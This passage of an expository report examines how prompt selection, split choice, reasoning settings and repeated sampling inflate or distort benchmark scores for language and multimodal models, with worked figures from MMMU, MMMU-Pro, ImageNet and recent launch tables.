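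The team had to choose the wording using the same five examples. In one method, cross-validation, the evaluator shows the model four of the examples and records the probability it gives to the right answer for the fifth. The evaluator repeats this with each example held out in turn, then picks the wording with the best average. The other method, based on minimum description length, has the model predict each example from those before it. Because the order of examples affects these models, the team averaged over all 120 possible orders.

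Both methods did only slightly better than picking a prompt at random. The chosen prompts scored 5 to 7 points below the prompt that did best on held-out questions, and closed 20% to 40% of the gap between the average prompt and the best one. The other 60% to 80% of the apparent gain from prompt selection therefore depended on labels that a true few-shot user wouldn't have. For the largest GPT-3 model, cross-validation found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random choice. For most model sizes, its choice beat the average prompt only about 56% of the time.

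The gap to the best prompt is probably itself somewhat inflated by selection. Perez and colleagues seem to have chosen the best prompt for each relation on the same 120 or so test examples they used to score it. With 12 equally good prompts and ρ = 0.7, that would raise the best prompt's score by three or four points, and by less if the prompts really differed in quality. Averaging over 41 relations doesn't remove this error, because it goes in the same direction every time.

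Even so, five examples were clearly too few to choose a prompt reliably. Alayrac and colleagues cited this research when they refused to validate Flamingo's prompts. It is much less relevant to an evaluator with MMMU's 900 validation questions, who can choose fairly well. But Perez and colleagues' other criticism still applies to that evaluator, because the result depends on hundreds of labels. They argue that a tuned few-shot method should be compared with methods that train on the same total number of labelled examples.

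### Programs that write and test prompts

Prompt search has since become largely automatic. A language model writes candidate prompts, and a program scores them and keeps the best. Hu and Tang studied this process on text-only tasks, including classifying questions by type (TREC) and bank customers' requests by topic (Banking77), and solving maths word problems (GSM8K). In each round, a Qwen model received the current instruction and four questions it had failed, and wrote four new versions. The program adopted the best new version if it beat the current instruction on the selection questions. The researchers then scored the resulting instruction on 600 questions that the search had never used.

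The main experiment, whose hypotheses were fixed beforehand in a written plan, had eight runs in each of four combinations of model and task. With 16 selection questions, the final instruction's score on them exceeded its held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points on average. With 256 questions, the excess was 1 to 5 points. A loop of this kind tests about 80 candidates, and for that many equally good prompts, with 50% accuracy and ρ = 0.7, the formula predicts similar gaps of 17 points for 16 questions and 4 points for 256. The match is partly a coincidence, because most of the rewrites were worse than the instruction they were meant to replace and each round built on the last. But it suggests the formula gives the right order of magnitude.

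Using more selection questions sometimes led to better instructions as well. On TREC, the smaller model's held-out accuracy rose by 13.7 points with 16 questions and by 24.2 points with 256. On GSM8K, the larger set made no detectable difference, and no version of the loop raised accuracy much.

Hu and Tang also tested GEPA, a published prompt optimiser in which a language model reflects on failures and proposes new instructions. With 16 validation questions, its scores were badly misleading:

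| Task | Gain on the 16 validation questions | Gain on 600 held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| TREC | 38.8 points | 19.2 points |
| Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 |

With 256 validation questions, the two columns differed by at most three points. Part of this improvement came from trying fewer prompts, because the larger set used up the computing budget after only three candidates. When the researchers allowed more computation, the validation score was still far too high with 16 questions and nearly accurate with 256. GEPA's developers reported their results on separate test sets, so these findings don't cast doubt on their published gains.

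Hu and Tang tried two stricter rules for adopting a new instruction. One was a significance test. The other chose the best candidate on half of the selection questions and adopted it only if it also won on the other half. Neither beat the simple rule over whole runs. Scoring the starting and current instructions on 64 unused questions worked better. It removed the average bias in the measured gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. The remaining error is sampling noise, and reducing it takes more questions.

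### Identical systems with unequal searches

Selection optimism can also distort comparisons between systems. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, simulated two equally able systems, with a true accuracy of about 59.6% for every prompt. They always tried three prompts for system B but varied the number for system A from three to fifty. They scored all the prompts on the same 500 questions and reported each system's best score. The third column of the table is calculated with the formula for equally good prompts, using ρ = 0.23, which follows from how the simulation generates its questions.

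| Prompts tried by A | A's optimism in the simulation | Optimism from the formula | How often A appeared to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 points | 1.6 | 48.3% |
| 5 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 62.1% |
| 10 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 76.4% |
| 20 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 86.3% |
| 50 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 94.0% |

System A won almost every time because it had tried fifty prompts and the other system only three. A correlation of 0.23 is low for prompts given to one model, so the optimism in a real comparison would probably be smaller. The mistaken ranking could still persist, because a higher correlation also makes the difference between the two scores less noisy, and a smaller bias is then enough to determine the winner.

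The usual confidence intervals don't reveal this. In a related simulation with 500 questions and 50 equally good prompts, Zhang and colleagues put a standard 95% interval around the winning prompt's score. The intervals were wide enough but centred too high, so they contained the true accuracy only 49.3% of the time. Every interval that missed was above the true accuracy.

The team argues that an evaluator should estimate the performance of the whole search procedure on new data instead of the score of one prompt that happened to win. They write this target as

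$$\theta(B) = \mathbb{E}\left[\mu(W_{\text{new}}, \hat{a}(B; D))\right]$$

Here *D* is the set of questions used for the search, *B* is the search budget and *â* is the prompt the search returns. μ gives the expected mark for that prompt on a new question, *W*. The average runs over new questions, over other sets *D* the evaluator might have had and over any randomness in the search. It therefore describes what a user would get on average by running the same search and using the prompt it returns.

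Estimating this directly would mean repeating the search many times. The team's method, SIREN, needs less computation because it starts after one search has finished. The evaluator freezes a shortlist of the best prompts and takes a pool of questions that the search did not use. The evaluator uses a random half of the pool to set each prompt's weight and the other half to measure the accuracy of the weighted mixture, then averages the results over ten random splits. Within a split, no question affects both the weights and the score, so choosing weights on the pool does not inflate the measured accuracy. The result is narrower than a direct estimate because it describes only a mixture of the prompts from one completed search.

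Zhang and colleagues tried SIREN on the maths and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a text-only exam benchmark. They had 176 cases, covering the two subjects, eleven open models, two search programs and four budgets. In each case, they compared the best prompt's score on the pool with a reference value for SIREN's weighted mixture. The best prompt's score was higher by 1.0 to 3.1 points on average, depending on the subject and search program. In 109 cases, the best prompt's score led to the same conclusion as the reference about whether tuning had beaten the default prompt. SIREN's estimate did so in 167 cases.

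These results make selection optimism look larger than it was. SIREN's weights are proportional to the exponential of each prompt's accuracy, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. A prompt with 40% accuracy gets only about 11% more weight than one with 30%, so the reference value is close to the plain average of the shortlist. Much of the winner's lead over that value is the difference between using the best prompt and using a nearly even mixture. In an appendix, the team compares each method with its own target. The winner's score is then only 0.22 points too high, and it leads to the right conclusion about tuning as often as SIREN does, in 165 of the 176 cases.

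The figure of 0.22 points is probably too low, because this reanalysis treats the questions in the pool as the whole population and so leaves out the luck in which questions the pool contained. A small value is still plausible, because the pools had more than 1,100 questions, the shortlists had at most ten prompts, and the prompts often differed in true accuracy, all of which keep optimism low.

### Why reused image benchmarks held up

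Image classification researchers have been choosing models on the same data for much longer. By 2019, they had been comparing models on the same ImageNet and CIFAR-10 images for almost ten years, and many had tuned their models directly on those images. If this had inflated scores badly, the models should score much lower on newly collected images.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected such images, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Their new test sets had 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. They divide the change in a model's error rate *L* into three parts:

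$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'})$$

*S* and *S′* are the old and new test sets, and *D* and *D′* are the larger populations of images they come from. The first bracket is the effect of adapting models to the old test set, which includes selection optimism. The second is the difference in difficulty between the two populations. The third is sampling error in the new test set, which was about one point, too small to explain the drop.

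To tell whether accuracy fell because models had adapted to the old test images or because the new images were harder, Recht and colleagues compared older and newer models. Newer models had benefited from more years of tuning on the same images, so adaptation should have made them lose the most, but they lost less than the older ones. On ImageNet, AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, while the top model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Accuracy on the new test set rose roughly linearly with accuracy on the old one, by 1.1 points per point for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10. The ranking of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest of the images they had collected, the models recovered almost exactly their original ImageNet accuracies.

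This comparison can't rule out inflation that was the same for every model, since that would look like a difference in difficulty. Machine-learning competitions provide a cleaner test. On the website Kaggle, competitors see their scores on a public set of questions while they work, and a private set from the same source decides the final ranking. Roelofs and colleagues (2019) studied about a hundred of these competitions and, according to *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), found little sign of substantial overfitting. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) adds that public scores predicted the private ranking remarkably well, even with thousands of teams competing.

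*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examines how often hyperparameter tuning, the search for good training settings, ends with settings that look better on validation data but do worse on new data. About 60% of the searches showed no such effect, but the rest did.

Selection causes little optimism here, largely because the test sets are big. With 50,000 ImageNet images and an accuracy of about 76%, the standard error is 0.19 points. Even if a researcher picked the best of a thousand equally good models, the formula gives an optimism of only about 0.4 points at ρ = 0.6.

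That correlation comes from Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*. They compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs and found that, on average, both models were right or both were wrong on 85% of images. Models with the same accuracies but unrelated errors would have matched in this way on 62%, so the correlation between two models' right-or-wrong scores was roughly 0.6. Because the models made many of the same errors, chance produced smaller differences between their accuracies, and choosing the highest scorer would overstate its accuracy less.

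Mania and colleagues also explain how much worse the problem could have been. If researchers fix *k* models before seeing any scores, the largest error is of the order of √(log *k* / *n*). If they use earlier scores to design later models, it can reach the order of √(*k* / *n*). To get near this limit, a researcher could make many random classifiers, keep those that happened to beat chance on the test set and combine their votes. The combined classifier would do well on those images and no better than chance on any others. For *k* = 100 and *n* = 900, the two expressions come to 0.07 and 0.33. Real researchers seem to have stayed far from the second limit, perhaps partly because they mostly check whether a new model beats the previous best and ignore it if it doesn't. Having many classes may help too. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* notes that theory suggests this makes a reused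 test set harder to overfit.

### From image models to prompts

Prompt search gets some of this protection too. Two prompts for one model use the same weights and much the same knowledge, so their marks should usually agree at least as closely as those of two different ImageNet models. The agreement will be weaker if one prompt allows reasoning and the other forbids it, or if one often produces unreadable answers. But such prompts also tend to differ in true accuracy, so luck has less effect on which one is chosen.

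The size of MMMU's validation set gives much less protection than ImageNet's against overstating a model's capability when the prompt is chosen on that set. At the same accuracy, the standard error on MMMU's 900 validation questions is more than seven times that on ImageNet's 50,000 images. Most MMMU questions also have only a few answer options, whereas ImageNet has 1,000 classes.

The stable rankings are less reassuring for prompts, because the ImageNet models ranged from 21% to 83% in accuracy and were easy to put in order, while prompts for one model are often within a point or two of each other. The order did change among ImageNet models that close together. The model in first place dropped to third on the new images, and the one in fourth place, originally 0.4 points behind the leader, rose to first. An evaluator choosing among prompts with similar scores could likewise pick the wrong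 one, although the loss in accuracy would be small.

Automatic prompt search is also faster than the old benchmark tuning. A program can test hundreds of candidates in a day and write each new one in response to the previous scores, sometimes after reading the failed questions. Research groups took years to make as many attempts on ImageNet, and they had a far larger set of images. Hu and Tang's loops show what can happen when such a program has only 16 questions. With several hundred questions and a short list of prompts written in advance, both the formula and the image results suggest that the validation score is too high by a point or two at most.

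## Which questions and whose prompts lie behind published scores

A validation score that is a point or two too high misleads readers when it is published as the main result, as has often happened with MMMU. It does no harm if evaluators use it only to choose a prompt and then publish the test score.

### Why teams publish validation scores

In their main results, Yue and colleagues list nine multimodal models with scores supplied by the models' own developers. Three of these, Adept's Fuyu-Heavy, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Google's Gemini Ultra, have a validation score but no test score. In the abstract, Yue and colleagues give GPT-4V 56% and Gemini Ultra 59% without noting that the first is a test score (55.7%) and the second a validation score (59.4%). GPT-4V scored 56.8% on the validation questions, so Gemini Ultra's lead on the same questions is 2.6 points instead of 3.7. With 900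 validation questions, a lead of that size could easily be chance.

Developers had practical reasons to prefer the validation split. They could mark validation answers themselves, but until February 2026 they had to send test predictions to an outside server, EvalAI. In *Add validation set to EvalAI*, the GitHub user dchichkov (2024) asked the MMMU team to let the server mark validation predictions as well, so that evaluators could compare its results with their own. According to dchichkov, multiple teams had resorted to reporting validation results, possibly because they didn't trust a test score they couldn't reproduce.

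The test split, with 10,500 questions, is also almost 12 times as large, so it costs more to run. It has no human scores, so models can be compared with people only on the validation split. Yue and colleagues recruited 90 college seniors, three for each subject, to answer the 30 validation questions in their field. The students could consult their textbooks but not the internet, and the best-performing students scored 88.6%.

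Evaluation software then made this habit the default. EvalScope runs MMMU on the validation split. According to its documentation, the test set requires submission, but the MMMU team has since released the test answers. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MMMU_DEV_VAL* catalogues a question set from another harness, VLMEvalKit, and models' recorded answers. The set has 1,050 items, as many as the development and validation splits combined.

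The official leaderboard on Yue, Ni and colleagues' benchmark website, *A Massive Multi-discipline Multimodal Understanding and Reasoning Benchmark for Expert AGI*, lists validation and test scores in separate columns and marks developers' own results with an asterisk. The other columns give the model's name, size and date. Readers can therefore see which questions a score comes from and who supplied it, but not which prompt produced it or how many prompts were tried.

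### How far validation scores exceed test scores

In the results that Yue and colleagues published, six of the models with developer-supplied scores have results on both splits, and their validation scores are 4.0 points higher on average. For the 11 multimodal models that Yue and colleagues ran themselves, the average difference is only 1.3 points. One possible explanation is that the developers had tuned their models or prompts on the validation questions.

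The user dchichkov reported a consistent gap even for models that had not used the validation set for optimisation. Xiang Yue, the benchmark's lead author, attributed the gap to the different mix of subjects in the two splits. The paper offers no explanation.

Yue's answer can be checked, at least roughly. The paper gives each model's test accuracy in six disciplines. Weighting those accuracies by the number of subjects in each discipline, as the validation split does, predicts the score the model would get if only the mix changed:

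$$\hat{a} = \sum_d \frac{m_d}{30}\, a_d$$

Here *a*_d is the model's test accuracy in discipline *d* and *m*_d is the number of subjects in it: four each for art and humanities, five each for business, science and medicine, and seven for engineering. LLaVA-1.6-34B scored 70.2% on humanities questions and 36.0% on science questions. Humanities questions make up 9% of the test split and 13% of the validation split, while science questions make up 23% of the test split and 17% of the validation split. The formula gives a validation score of 46.8%, 2.1 points above the model's test score of 44.7%. The model's actual validation score was 51.1%.

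The table applies the same calculation to the other models. The last column shows the part of the gap that the mix of disciplines does not explain.

| Model | Validation | Test | Gap | Due to mix | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emu2-Chat | 36.3% | 34.1% | 2.2 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Yi-VL-6B | 39.1% | 37.8% | 1.3 | 1.6 | −0.3 |
| Yi-VL-34B | 45.9% | 41.6% | 4.3 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 51.1% | 44.7% | 6.4 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
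| InternVL-Chat-V1.2 | 51.6% | 46.2% | 5.4 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Qwen-VL-MAX | 51.4% | 46.8% | 4.6 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Average of these six (run by developers) | 45.9% | 41.9% | 4.0 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4V (run by the MMMU team) | 56.8% | 55.7% | 1.1 | 2.3 | −1.2 |

So Yue's explanation is correct, but it accounts for a little under half of the gap in the developers' scores. It may account for somewhat more, because the number of test questions also varies between subjects within a discipline, and the published scores are not detailed enough to correct for that. For the 11 models that the MMMU team ran, the mix of questions accounts for 0.9 points of the 1.3-point gap.

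### Four explanations for the remainder

Tuning on the validation questions may explain the remaining two points or so of the developers' gap. On 900 questions, picking the highest-scoring of ten to a hundred equally good prompts would typically add 1.4 to 2.3 points. The developers may also have compared training runs or data mixtures by their MMMU validation scores, and each comparison is another chance to pick one that scored well by luck. Tuning could therefore produce a gap of this size, but it would take a long search among nearly equal candidates, and there is no record of how many the developers tried.

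The 11 models that the MMMU team ran are also a poor control group, because some of them may have used prompts that the team tuned on the validation split.

The validation questions may also be easier than test questions from the same discipline. The paper's results for text-only language models offer some evidence of this. Yue and colleagues tested four such models, then tested two of them again, once with text extracted from the images and once with machine-written captions, for eight results in all. These average 2.0 points higher on validation than on test, and the mix of disciplines accounts for half of that difference. If easier questions account for the other point, they would explain nearly half of what is left of the developers' gap. But the eight results come from only four models, all with accuracies of around a third.

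Weak models also affect the comparison. Random choice scores 23.9% on the test split, and five of the 11 models run by the MMMU team scored between 26% and 28%. A model that is mostly guessing gains almost nothing from easier questions or a more favorable mix of subjects, and the average gap is 0.4 points for these five models, compared with 2.0 for the other six. Most of the apparent contrast between the developers and the MMMU team disappears when models of similar strength are compared. Emu2-Chat and Yi-VL-6B, the two weakest models run by developers, have gaps of 2.2 and 1.3 points, about the same as LLaVA-1.5 or InstructBLIP, which the MMMU team ran.

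The whole excess comes from four models with test scores between 41% and 47%, and the MMMU team ran no models that scored in that range. GPT-4V is the only stronger model with both a validation and a test score, and the gap between them is small. This is evidence against the idea that strong models always do much better on the validation questions, but one model is too few to be sure.

Chance is the last candidate. At these accuracies, the difference between a model's validation and test scores has a standard error *s* of about 1.7 points, nearly all of it from the smaller split. Averaging *k* models reduces the error less than one might expect, because they all answered the same questions. If their errors have a correlation of *r*, the standard error of the average is

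$$SE_{\text{mean}} = s\sqrt{\frac{1+(k-1)r}{k}}$$

With six models and *r* = 0.5, the standard error is 1.3 points, so a remainder of 2.2 is less than two standard errors from zero. Six models with gaps in the same direction are weaker evidence than they seem, because if the 900 validation questions happened to suit one model, they probably suited the others as well.

The results are therefore weak evidence of tuning, but they do show that the choice of split matters, whatever the cause. GPT-4V leads InternVL-Chat-V1.2 by 5.2 points on validation and by 9.5 on test. LLaVA-1.6-34B trails Qwen-VL-MAX by 0.3 points on validation and by 2.1 on test. A reader who sees only validation scores would think that the open models of early 2024 had come much closer to GPT-4V than they had.

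Now that the test answers are public, a researcher could separate these explanations with little work. Running several models on both splits with a prompt fixed in advance would show how large the gap is without prompt tuning, and comparing that with the gap for tuned prompts would show how much tuning adds. These experiments would not show whether the validation questions, whose answers had been public for years, were in some models' training data.

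### MMMU-Pro's single split

Yue and colleagues describe no split of MMMU-Pro for choosing prompts, and EvalScope's documentation page for the benchmark, *MMMU-PRO*, lists the 1,730 questions as one split, named "test". Anyone who compares prompts on MMMU-Pro is therefore using the same questions that produce the score. The MMMU team did this when it published the better of two prompts' results for each model. With only two prompts, this inflates scores by at most about 0.4 points on average, but a search over fifty prompts would be harder to justify.

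The natural alternative, tuning on MMMU's validation questions and then running MMMU-Pro once, would reuse some questions because the two sets overlap. A copy of some MMMU-Pro questions on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets, includes their original identifiers. One begins with "validation_Clinical_Medicine" and another with "test_Agriculture", so MMMU-Pro includes questions from both of MMMU's larger splits, with new answer options.

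The overlap hardly matters for prompt selection. If MMMU-Pro draws evenly from all of MMMU, about 8% of its questions, or 135, come from the validation split. If choosing the prompt on that split inflated scores on those questions by 1.4 points, the total score would rise by about a tenth of a point. An evaluator can avoid even this by using the question identifiers to exclude the shared questions from the prompt search.

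The overlap also affects how to read the drop of 16.8 to 26.9 points from MMMU to MMMU-Pro, which Yue and colleagues measured from MMMU's validation scores. MMMU-Pro has between 50 and 60 questions in every subject, so its subject mix is close to the validation split's and doesn't distort the comparison. But most of its questions probably come from the test split. If validation questions are slightly easier or models had been tuned on them, a point or two of the drop is not due to the harder format. That is a small share of a 17-point drop, but a larger share of the first step, in which GPT-4o fell 4.4 points from the validation questions to the filtered questions with four options.

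### One benchmark name, several scores

The official MMMU-Pro score combines two versions of the test, one with ten answer options and one with screenshots. By default, EvalScope instead runs a version with up to four options. The large comparison in *MMMU Pro* (2026), by Vals AI, a company that evaluates models independently, also uses up to four. Yue and colleagues report that GPT-4o gets 64.7% with four options but an official score of 51.9%, so two scores almost 13 points apart can both be called MMMU-Pro.

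Such a mismatch may explain some disagreements between published scores for newer models. LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark results, lists 42 MMMU-Pro scores, all reported by the models' developers. The highest is 81.2%, for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Vals AI got 87.5% for the same model with four options and very high reasoning effort. A model that scores 87.5% with some lucky guesses among four options would still score about 85.5% with ten, if the extra options only made guessing harder. The remaining gap of about four points could come from the extra options being tempting, from the screenshots or from different settings, so both scores could be correct.

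When evaluators use the same format and let the model reason, they get similar results. Vals AI measured 64.0% and 62.2% for two later versions of GPT-4o, close to the 64.7% that Yue and colleagues found. Ismithdeen and colleagues got 66.5% with a step-by-step prompt, but 53.5% when they asked for the answer letter directly. For this model, changing the type of prompt changed the score about three times as much as changing the team, software and model version together.

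Evaluations can also differ in how they report scores. Inspect Evals, a collection of benchmarks from a UK government body, uses the MMMU authors' prompts but reports separate accuracies for multiple-choice and open questions. To compare these with a published MMMU score, a reader has to combine them, weighting each by its share of the questions. If a model gets 80% of the multiple-choice questions and 50% of the open ones right, its overall score is about 0.94 × 80 + 0.06 × 50 = 78.2%, whereas a simple average would give 65%.

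FlagEvalMM, another harness, uses a modified version of the official marking code. On the GitHub page of VLMEvalKit, which the OpenCompass project maintains, a user complained in March 2024 that the code for marking MMMU's open questions was "completely wrong". The complaint alone doesn't establish that the code was wrong. Open questions make up only 6% of the benchmark, so even serious errors in marking them would usually change the total score by a few points at most, though that would be enough to reorder models with similar scores.

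### The same prompt for every model

The MMMU team's published results don't show which models ran with a default prompt and which with a tuned one. The asterisk on scores supplied by developers shows only who ran the evaluation, not how the prompt was worded or whether the score comes from one answer per question. A reader therefore can't subtract the advantage of a tuned prompt, even though the formula gives a rough idea of how large it might be.

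Third-party evaluators usually solve this by giving every model the same prompt. Vals AI takes its prompt from the MMMU project's own code and publishes it in full. The instructions are to think step by step and put the answer on the last line. Every model answers each question once at temperature 0. Models with a separate reasoning mode may produce up to 16,384 tokens, and the others up to 8,192. The answer extraction allows for the formatting symbols that some models put around their answers. Vals AI tested 93 models and model settings this way and estimated a standard error of about one percentage point.

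A shared prompt removes the suspicion that one developer searched harder than another for a good prompt. It can still suit some models better than others. For example, a plain prompt put InternVL2.5-38B ahead of GPT-4o, and a free choice of prompts reversed the order. A shared prompt also doesn't guarantee that the evaluation software works with every model. In the Vals AI comparison, Qwen 3.5 Plus scored 22.8%, slightly below random choice, while Qwen 3.5 Flash scored 81.9%. Grok 4.5 scored 61.8%, compared with 83.1% for its predecessor, Grok 4.3, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 46.1% in its reasoning mode.

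Vals AI gives no reason for these results. Answers that the program couldn't read, or that never reached the last line, seem much more likely than a real loss of ability. Long responses alone can't explain Qwen's result, because the two siblings used almost the same number of tokens per question. A developer would notice such a result, look at the responses and fix the problem before publishing. Finding and fixing these problems is an advantage of having developers run their own models, but it is also the first step of a prompt search.

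An identical prompt also leaves the amount of reasoning free to vary. Vals AI ran several models twice, with the reasoning mode on and off. Both runs asked for step-by-step thinking, but the scores still differed:

| Model | Reasoning mode off | Reasoning mode on | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 63.4% | 72.8% | 9.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (April 2025) | 68.0% | 71.9% | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 73.7% | 77.5% | 3.8 |
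| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71.5% | 75.1% | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 81.1% | 83.0% | 1.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (September 2025) | 79.5% | 80.8% | 1.3 |

Most of these differences are larger than the amount by which a short prompt search on a few hundred questions inflates a score. For recent models, a score reported without its reasoning setting can therefore mislead more than a score from a prompt picked out of ten.

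By September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 led on MMMU-Pro with 90.6%, the next 14 entries were within about three points, and Vals AI had stopped running the benchmark on new models because performance had saturated. Vals AI concluded that the best models had slightly surpassed the best human experts, at 88.6%. That human figure comes from MMMU's 900 validation questions. Yue and colleagues carried it over to MMMU-Pro by calculation, without testing anyone again, so the models and the experts answered different questions. The two-point difference is also within the combined sampling error. The models are clearly in the same range as the experts, but these numbers don't establish which did better.

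### Settings in a developer's launch announcement

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 launch page for the model, includes neither MMMU nor MMMU-Pro. Most of its results are for computer use, programming, science and other professional work, where models often use tools and take many steps. On those tasks, the prompt is only one of several settings that can raise a score.

OpenAI says that, as a general rule, each score is the highest that the model reached at any of its effort levels, which determine how much reasoning it does. Choosing an effort level this way is like choosing a prompt on the scored questions, and it inflates scores most when several levels are about equally good. Suppose three levels each have an expected accuracy of 60% on a benchmark of 200 questions, with a correlation of 0.7 between their marks. The best of the three would score about 1.6 points too high on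 average. The rule also leaves readers unsure how much computation a given score took.

Other settings vary from one benchmark to the next. OpenAI lists two scores for GPT-6 Astra on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions: 59.1% without tools and 65.0% with them. On FrontierCode, a programming benchmark, the model ran with a model-specific prompt, a developer message (a standing instruction that comes before the task) similar to part of the one it has in Codex, OpenAI's programming product. On the extended version of FrontierCode, GPT-6 Astra scored 64.5% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 64.9%. Because the margin is so small, it would help to know what both models would score with a plain instruction and with one written for them.

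The message from Codex is arguably realistic, because customers will use the model with similar instructions. OpenAI warns that it ran its evaluations in a research environment or through its API, and that the results may differ slightly from ChatGPT's because of different system prompts and tools. So the scores come from a setup that may not match any one product.

Comparisons with competitors are harder to interpret because the models may not have been tested in the same way. On BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, OpenAI lists 95.9% for its own model and 84.3% for Claude Fable 5.1. According to a footnote, the Claude scores reflect three modifications to the evaluation, which Anthropic describes in its own documentation. The 11.6-point gap may therefore partly reflect a difference between the tests. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, OpenAI used Claude scores obtained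 with the official settings instead of Anthropic's results with modified tasks and grading. OpenAI discloses both choices, which is more than many launch tables offer.

### Independent runs and repeated answers

A third party can hold more of this constant. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) presents the company's version of VIALS, a Handshake AI benchmark of questions about scientific images. In one task, the model has to estimate the molecular weight of spot 22 in an image of a gel that has separated proteins by size. Every model runs in the same open-source harness, with the same tools for running code and enlarging or cropping the image.

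Models use these tools very differently. GPT-6 Astra enlarged the gel once and gave the correct range, 40 to 50 kilodaltons, after six turns. Claude Sonnet 5.5 measured the reference bands, calculated the weight and reached the same answer in 18 turns. Grok 4.7 looked at 20 images over 27 turns and got it wrong, apparently because it measured the position of the printed label instead of the faint spot. A common harness gives every model the same tools, so the score partly measures how well the model uses them. It isn't comparable with a score from a single look at the image.

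Reasoning effort isn't quite uniform even here. The leader, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, ran at "high", while most of the other models named in the article ran at "max" and Grok 4.7 ran at "xhigh". Companies define these levels themselves, so no setting means the same amount of reasoning for every model. Artificial Analysis therefore names the level beside each score and publishes the cost per task, which ranged from $0.02 to $1.77.

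It also ran each of the 161 tasks three times and counted a task only if all three answers were correct. Gemini 4 Carbon passed 103 tasks (64%) and GPT-6 Astra passed 101 (63%). Each score has a standard error of 3.8 points, so a two-task lead is almost no evidence of which model is better.

The scoring rule has a far larger effect on Kimi K3.1 Pro. Both it and GPT-6 Astra solved about three quarters of the tasks at least once, so the two models would have tied if the evaluators had counted any success. But Kimi solved only 45% of the tasks all three times, which puts it 18 points behind GPT-6 Astra under the stricter rule. The usual accuracy from a single answer must lie between each model's two scores, because a task solved in one or two of the three runs counts as one or two thirds of a task in the average. That gives between 55% and 65% for Kimi and between 67% and 71% for GPT-6 Astra.

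Some evaluators instead use the repeats to improve the answer, by taking a majority vote and submitting the model's most common answer. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time. A vote among three answers is right with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 65%. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the vote lowers that to 35%. Voting therefore raises a benchmark score when the model gives the right answer more often than any other on most of the questions it answers inconsistently. Voting uses no labels, so it is compatible with every definition of zero-shot, but the score no longer measures the accuracy a user gets from asking once.

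Counting a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds is even more generous, because somebody has to know which attempt was right. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in SRE-Bench, a test of analysing compiled software, in a single attempt and 99.2% within four. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 55.9% in a single attempt and 68.7% within four. Comparing one model's four-attempt score with another's single-attempt score would therefore give the first model 11 to 13 points just for the extra attempts.

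Independent evaluators don't always test a model at its best. Roboflow (2026), a company that sells computer-vision software, tested GPT-6 Astra at low effort on its own image tasks in November 2026. The model scored 71.4% and ranked seventh of 51. The result helps customers who need quick and cheap answers about images, but it can't be compared with a score that OpenAI chose as the highest across all effort levels.

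## What few-shot examples and fine-tuning add

Higher reasoning effort and repeated answers can raise a model's score without any labels. An evaluator who has labelled questions, such as the 900 in MMMU's validation split, can choose a prompt by testing candidates on them, include some in the prompt as solved examples, or train the model on them.

| Use of the labelled questions | What it changes | What the model can gain | Usual name for the score |
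|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a prompt | The fixed wording | An instruction that suits it better | Zero-shot |
| Solved examples | The input for every question | The answer format, the set of answers and the task itself | Few-shot |
| Training | The weights | All of these, plus new knowledge and skills | Fine-tuned |

Evaluators usually call a score zero-shot if they used labels only to choose the prompt, because the term describes what the model receives. The prompt contains no solved questions and the weights stay the same, so anyone can reuse the prompt without labels. Under this convention, a prompt chosen using 900 labelled MMMU questions gives a zero-shot score, even though putting five solved questions in the prompt would make the score few-shot.

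### What a solved example can convey

*Mimicking or Reasoning* (2025) separates tasks that are well defined without examples, such as captioning and most question answering, from tasks that only the examples define. In one task of the second kind, operator induction, the model has to work out from solved sums which operation an unknown symbol stands for. In another, it has to recognise objects under invented category names. A low zero-shot score on these tasks means little, because nobody could solve them without examples.

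MMMU's questions are well defined. The overhead cost in the Baxter question is $7 whether or not the model has seen other accounting problems. Examples can still show the model the answer format and the possible answers. They can also show how the data's labellers distinguished, for instance, a hateful meme from one that is merely rude.

Wang, Wu and colleagues add another possibility, which is that examples change how the model goes about answering. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), they describe a model that sees a picture of a three-legged peacock and has to give the number of visible legs. The model can recognise the bird and recall that peacocks have two legs, or it can count. The team writes the probability of an answer *A* as

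$$p(A \mid I, Q, D) = \sum_s p(A \mid I, Q, s)\; p(s \mid I, Q, D)$$

where *I* is the image, *Q* the question, *D* the solved examples and *s* a way of answering. The examples affect only the last factor, the probability that the model uses each way.

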